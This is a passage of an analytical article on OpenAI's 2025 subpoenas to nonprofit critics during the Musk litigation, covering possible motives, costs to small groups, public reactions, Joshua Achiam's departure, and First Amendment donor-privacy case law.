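OpenAI had also treated some of these critics differently a few months earlier. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California's attorney general in May, answered a petition by nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI said it valued the "voice and critical work" of civic leaders but thought the petition contained serious misconceptions. By October it had subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had organized the petition campaign.

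### What came out in 2026

If OpenAI had found a payment from Musk to one of these groups, it had good opportunities to say so in 2026, such as Kwon's April 6 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that Kwon asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his efforts to block the restructuring.

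The Sacramento Bee obtained the letter. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding and cited a New Yorker story published that day. The story reported that Musk had hired investigators to compile opposition research on Altman, including by tracking his flights. Lehane called it a coordinated effort by two of the world's richest people.

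The New Yorker's reporting makes OpenAI's general suspicion more plausible than it seemed in 2025. If the reporting is right, Musk was willing to pay others to work against the company secretly. But those people were investigators looking into Altman's private life, and neither news account of the letter mentions Encode, The Midas Project or any other subpoenaed nonprofit. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to show the attorneys general any proof that Musk had secretly paid a charity to fight the restructuring, so the apparent absence of such proof is moderately good evidence that OpenAI had none. It may have had none partly because some subpoena recipients handed over so little.

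The trial did not fill the gap, because the jury was not asked whether Musk had harassed OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that in January the judge refused to throw out Musk's claim that OpenAI broke a promise to operate as a charitable trust, and sent the case to a jury. According to Local News Matters, the jury had to decide whether OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, and Altman were liable on Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and whether Microsoft had helped.

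On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the suit, and that Musk vowed to appeal.

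Covert funding could have mattered most to OpenAI's counterclaims, which were still unresolved. Outside the courthouse, the company's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said that OpenAI was preparing to bring them, according to *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026). The jury found that Musk had missed a deadline, so its verdict doesn't settle whether he was behind any of OpenAI's critics. No public evidence from the case has connected him to their campaigns against the restructuring.

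### Four explanations

OpenAI may have wanted to intimidate its critics, to learn their plans and sources, or to uncover a connection to Musk that it sincerely suspected. These motives can overlap, since OpenAI could have suspected Musk's involvement and also welcomed the chance to read Encode's correspondence. Or nobody at the company may have had much of a goal, and its aggressive outside lawyers may have just followed their usual practice.

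If OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, the subpoenas only had to be alarming and expensive to answer. They could target active critics with no connection to the lawsuit, and OpenAI would not need to pursue the documents after serving them. Much of what happened fits this explanation. OpenAI did not limit its most burdensome requests to material about Musk, most of the known recipients had campaigned without joining the case, and OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to enforce the demands against Encode. The same facts fit Calvin's other charge, that OpenAI wanted to imply Musk was behind all its critics, which O'Leary could suggest in a newspaper even if OpenAI won no motions in court.

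The attorney Ray Seilie made the good point in OpenAI's favor that the company did not demand depositions (sworn questioning by its lawyers). Subjecting a three-person nonprofit's general counsel to hours of hostile questions would have been an obvious way to frighten the group. That OpenAI didn't do this is evidence against a campaign of maximum pressure, but weaker evidence against a milder one, because depositions would have required more effort from OpenAI and given the recipients a stronger reason to go to a judge.

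Calvin also pointed to Lehane's reputation, quoting one of Lehane's former campaign colleagues, who told the New Yorker that "the goal was intimidation." The colleague was talking about a different campaign, and Calvin offered no evidence that Lehane had chosen the subpoenas' recipients or questions.

The wording of the requests best fits the explanation that OpenAI was looking for its opponents' plans and sources. OpenAI asked for all their funders, all their documents on the restructuring and all their messages about the bills they were working on, as a company would if it wanted to know what they were planning, who paid them and who talked to them. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation suspected as much. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that current and former OpenAI employees had probably spoken to Encode about SB 53, a whistleblower bill, and would not have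 wanted the company to read their messages.

OpenAI did not pursue the recipients who refused, although someone who wants documents usually fights for them. It may still have hoped that some recipients would comply, since a subpoena is easy to send and a recipient without a good lawyer might have complied. Page could not decide whether the subpoenas were a "fishing expedition" or deliberate intimidation, and called the first the less bad option.

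**Sincere suspicion of Musk.** OpenAI asked about Musk in both subpoenas that Kwon published, and it also raised the idea of competitor funding outside the lawsuit. The Tesla Place episode adds slight support, since it looks like a mistake made by people who really were looking for Musk. Some people at OpenAI therefore probably did believe in the connection. But that belief doesn't explain why OpenAI requested material unrelated to him. It did not need all of Legal Advocates' documents on SB 1047 to find out whether Musk was paying the group. Sincere suspicion would also make some persistence likely, but OpenAI seems to have given up on Encode without getting the answers it wanted.

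The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI's leaders might not have wanted to harass anyone, but might have hired lawyers who use "scorched-earth tactics all the time" and failed to watch them closely. He didn't think this was much better than deliberate harassment, and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the phrase "scorched earth" extremely hyperbolic.

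The conduct of the wider case gives Lee's theory some support. In July 2025 Gonzalez Rogers said that both sides had over-litigated, and in August the magistrate judge objected to the scale of OpenAI's discovery into the takeover bid. OpenAI's lawyers were already fighting Musk and Meta this way and may have treated a one-man watchdog the same. Grimmelmann told Field that Kwon's reasoning might suit litigation "between behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when the targets were nonprofits. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

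Even with boilerplate, the lawyers would have needed to learn which California bills each group had worked on. The theory also explains later events less well. It could explain what happened in August, when OpenAI's leaders might not have read the requests. But by September O'Leary was defending the subpoenas to a newspaper, and on October 2 OpenAI sent one to the Future of Life Institute. When Calvin published his complaint eight days later, Kwon could have blamed an overzealous law firm and withdrawn the SB 53 request. As thezvi points out, the company had reversed itself in 2024 after a former employee exposed exit agreements that threatened departing staff with losing their equity if they criticized it. This time Kwon posted the requests himself and called the subpoena routine.

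## Costs, public reaction and what could hold OpenAI to account

A small nonprofit that receives a broad subpoena has to find a lawyer, whatever the sender's motive. Encode's lawyer worked for free, and Calvin told Field that this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had an income below $75,000, so a bill in the tens of thousands would have been a large part of its annual budget. Grimmelmann said that searching the records and answering in detail would be expensive, and that asking a judge to cancel the subpoena would cost about as much. A letter of objection is far cheaper, but a recipient usually needs a lawyer to know that a letter is enough.

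After the subpoenas, every insurer Johnston approached for cover against legal costs turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers are wary of anyone already involved in a lawsuit, so they might have refused him even if OpenAI had asked only about Musk's money. But a watchdog that publishes accusations against rich companies needs this cover more than most nonprofits do. Johnston told Field that being uninsurable was "another way of constraining speech."

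The confidential sources behind The OpenAI Files risked being exposed. Johnston says in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to and what they discussed. He did not hand over everything the company requested, and no source is known to have been exposed. But a former employee deciding whether to talk to him could not have known how well he would resist.

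Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism" of OpenAI, whether the company was fishing for information or trying to intimidate people. The phrase is apt because the burden fell only on critics and OpenAI could impose it with very little effort. The size of the burden depended heavily on luck, though, since a group with a volunteer lawyer lost mainly time and sleep.

### Did the critics go quiet?

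The subpoenas had no visible chilling effect (a retreat from lawful speech for fear of the consequences) on the best-known recipients. Calvin published his accusation as soon as SB 53 was signed. The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence less than three weeks after its October subpoena. Fortune reported that in February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI denied. Johnston was still giving interviews about the subpoenas that year.

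The San Francisco Foundation also kept up its criticism. After the restructuring, its representative Judith Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, that the OpenAI Foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles."

This is good evidence that OpenAI failed to silence these groups, but much weaker evidence that nobody was deterred. We know about the recipients who spoke up, and they may be the boldest. A donor who decided not to give, or an employee who decided not to call, would leave no trace. Neither Calvin nor Johnston told Goldman or Field of losing a donor or a source, so a wider deterrent effect is plausible but unproven. They did describe fear, and Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company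 come after you."

### Reactions inside and outside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on October 10. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great." He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight Musk over things that were already public and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." He argued that dangerous uses of power come from many small borderline choices that nobody challenges.

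Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas and said its staff should know about them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as no friend of safety advocates, told Kwon that the published requests did not support Kwon's account of them.

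A few people thought the reaction went too far or gave OpenAI some credit. Ngo objected to the phrase "scorched earth", but he did not defend the requests themselves in the exchange thezvi reproduced. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told OpenAI that it seemed to have overreached but thanked it for using courts "like a civilized institution." He reasoned that a company acting through human courts exposes itself to human legal criticism, which is better than covert, AI-assisted intimidation. He has a point, since outsiders can read and criticize the text of a subpoena. But no judge ever examined the requests to the nonprofits, so the criticism came almost entirely from social media and the press.

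Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst, worried that AI companies may soon have exclusive access to large numbers of AI agents that can do legal work, and he wanted OpenAI to show restraint before lawsuits become a contest of computing power. The same kind of tool could also help a three-person nonprofit draft its objections cheaply, but only if the nonprofit can use models about as good as the company's own.

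### The 2024 retreat and the 2025 defense

Achiam compared the subpoenas with what he considered OpenAI's most significant crisis up to then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company, although he expected to lose his equity. In May of that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had been threatening departing staff with the loss of their equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and within about a week the company was releasing former employees from their promises not to criticize it. Kwon told Vox that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused.

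Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas twice in 2025. There is no sign that OpenAI has since apologized, withdrawn the requests or adopted a rule against sending such demands to nonprofits. OpenAI may have quietly changed its practice, but the lack of further subpoenas in the Musk case is not evidence of that, because discovery had closed.

The most likely reason OpenAI backed down in 2024 but not in 2025 is that the 2024 threat was to its own people. Every current employee with equity could expect to face the same clause on leaving, and OpenAI needed those employees in a way it did not need Encode. An admission of fault in October 2025 might also have given Musk's lawyers something to use, but OpenAI could still have quietly told Calvin's lawyer that it was dropping request 7.

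thezvi wrote that an apology from Altman would have removed about half of the concern the episode caused. A reader of the post replied that Altman apologizes after every scandal and that nothing inside the company changes. On the exit agreements that seems too harsh, because OpenAI did release people from them. Still, a promise to stop would have been worth more than an expression of regret.

Four months after Achiam's post, OpenAI broke up the team he led. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist." *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments.

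In July 2026 Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI after nine years. 秦 (2026) reports in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* that he gave no particular reason and said he had been thinking about it for a long time. 吕 (2026) writes in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* that the futurist job was a nominal post and that Achiam had lost the power to review products before launch. He probably never had much of that power, since Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes his team's work as explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and checking that internal operations were consistent with it.

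None of this shows retaliation. Achiam kept a senior title and stayed for nine months after his post. He also testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had once called him a jackass in an argument over AI safety, which did little to help Musk's side. Several others left around the same time, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him alongside the company's heads of ethics and safety systems. Still, an employee considering a similar post might notice that he lost his team.

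### What the courts protect

The First Amendment's associational privilege can protect an advocacy group from a private company's subpoena. The amendment restricts governments, not companies, but OpenAI needs a judge's order to force a recipient to obey a subpoena, and that order is an act of government.

The doctrine goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the civil rights group from the state, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its membership list. When the group refused, the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

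*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to OpenAI's case because private litigants made the demand. Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had passed it. The appeals court applied the strict test that OpenAI would have had to meet for its three broadest requests.

The test requires showing a likely chilling effect, and Encode could not have pointed to anything like the violence the NAACP's members faced. The Midas Project had a better argument because some of its sources were former OpenAI employees, who could reasonably still be nervous after the company's threats over equity, which it dropped in 2024.

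In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The state said it needed the list to police fraud. The justices found, six to three, that the state rarely used the list for that purpose and had not tailored the rule to it. OpenAI's Request 5 to Calvin was broader in one way, since it covered the names of all contributors, not just the largest.

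The newest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). New Jersey's attorney general had sent a religious nonprofit a subpoena for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. The lower courts threw out the nonprofit's challenge because no state court had yet ordered the nonprofit to comply. On April 29, 2026, the justices unanimously reversed, holding that the injury begins when the demand "is made" and continues "for as long as it remains outstanding," as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains.

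The reasoning undercuts Kwon's argument that "all documents" was only an opening position. New Jersey made a similar argument, that its subpoena had no force until a court backed it, but at oral argument Justice Elena Kagan doubted that this would reassure an ordinary recipient. A small nonprofit that receives a 15-page demand doesn't know that the sender may never enforce it.

However, the ruling would not have let Encode sue OpenAI, because First Choice relied on a civil rights statute that covers state officials. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) also stresses that the justices decided only whether the group could bring its challenge, not whether the subpoena was unconstitutional. Encode could already challenge a federal subpoena before a federal judge, but the ruling would now give it better support for arguing that the demand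 itself had done harm.

*X Corp. v. Media Matters* shows that a court can suspend a demand for a nonprofit's records when someone pays to contest it. Musk's company sued Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, in 2023 over a report that X had placed big brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X then demanded records identifying the group's donors, and the trial judge ordered Media Matters to produce them. In October 2024 a federal appeals court suspended that order, finding that the demand was probably disproportionate to the needs of the case.

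Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits critical of X. The comparison fits the requests for donor records well. OpenAI arguably had a weaker claim to those records than Musk did, since Media Matters was a defendant in his litigation and the groups OpenAI subpoenaed were not parties to its case. The harm was less comparable. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees, and Encode and The Midas Project faced nothing on that scale.

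Encode had no reason to seek such a ruling, because a motion would have taken up a volunteer lawyer's time in a dispute Encode had in effect already won. The next small group therefore has no decision to cite against OpenAI.

### The interest in knowing who pays

It matters whether a competitor is secretly funding a campaign. Officials weighing a petition against the restructuring could reasonably have given it less weight if Musk had paid for it, and companies do sometimes set up front groups. OpenAI could also point to some suggestive timing. Johnston said in October 2025 that The Midas Project was 19 months old, so he founded it around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit. (That was also months before OpenAI proposed the restructuring.)

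But OpenAI could have served this interest by asking each nonprofit a few questions about whether Musk, xAI or anyone acting for them had given it money, promised it money or helped direct its campaign. It could have asked for a sworn answer and gone to a judge if it had evidence that the answer was false. Johnston said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish." In *Bonta*, the Supreme Court did not let California demand even the largest donors' names from every charity, although California, unlike OpenAI, was responsible for policing charities.

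### Checks outside the courtroom

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company when the subpoenas went out, so its directors could have told management to narrow them. No public evidence suggests that they did. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that under the new structure, the nonprofit holds about 26 percent of the company and the two boards largely overlap. Directors who sit on both boards would have to restrain a litigation strategy that they also oversee.

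A more independent board might not do much better. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that Altman and the investors will hold considerable power however the board seats are allocated. He points to 2023, when the board fired Altman and then had to take him back.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most leverage in the fall of 2025 because they were still reviewing the restructuring. Hedley, who helped write the Not For Private Gain letter, said in the same discussion that an attorney general can sue a nonprofit that fails to put its charitable purpose first. Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and he said nobody had ever held one to account that way. Both attorneys general let the restructuring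 proceed in late October after OpenAI made commitments about safety and the nonprofit's control. Neither is known to have acted on the subpoenas.

The attorneys general had a stake in this discovery dispute, though they may have thought it was the federal judge's business. OpenAI had asked for everything the groups held on its governance, which would include their letters to the attorneys general. An official who depends on outsiders for information about a charity has reason to care if the charity's company demands to see that information.

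California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, though over incidents involving its AI models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's employees can't object to subpoenas they haven't heard about, and if Adler is right, most of them learned of these from Calvin. Public attention led Kwon to publish the requests, but it did not get OpenAI to withdraw anything. Without the published requests, nobody outside the company could have tested its explanation.

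Publicity also hurt the critics. Landymore reports that news coverage of the dispute deterred the insurers, and Bell complained to Field that people were now discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring. Some of the coverage was also sloppy. In Landymore's headline, OpenAI representatives bring "threats" to critics' houses, but it was a hired process server who knocked on Johnston's door, while Johnston was in another state.

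SB 53's whistleblower protections did not take effect until January 2026, and they would have been of little use here anyway. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Neither Achiam's public post about a subpoena nor an employee's confidential conversation with The Midas Project would qualify.
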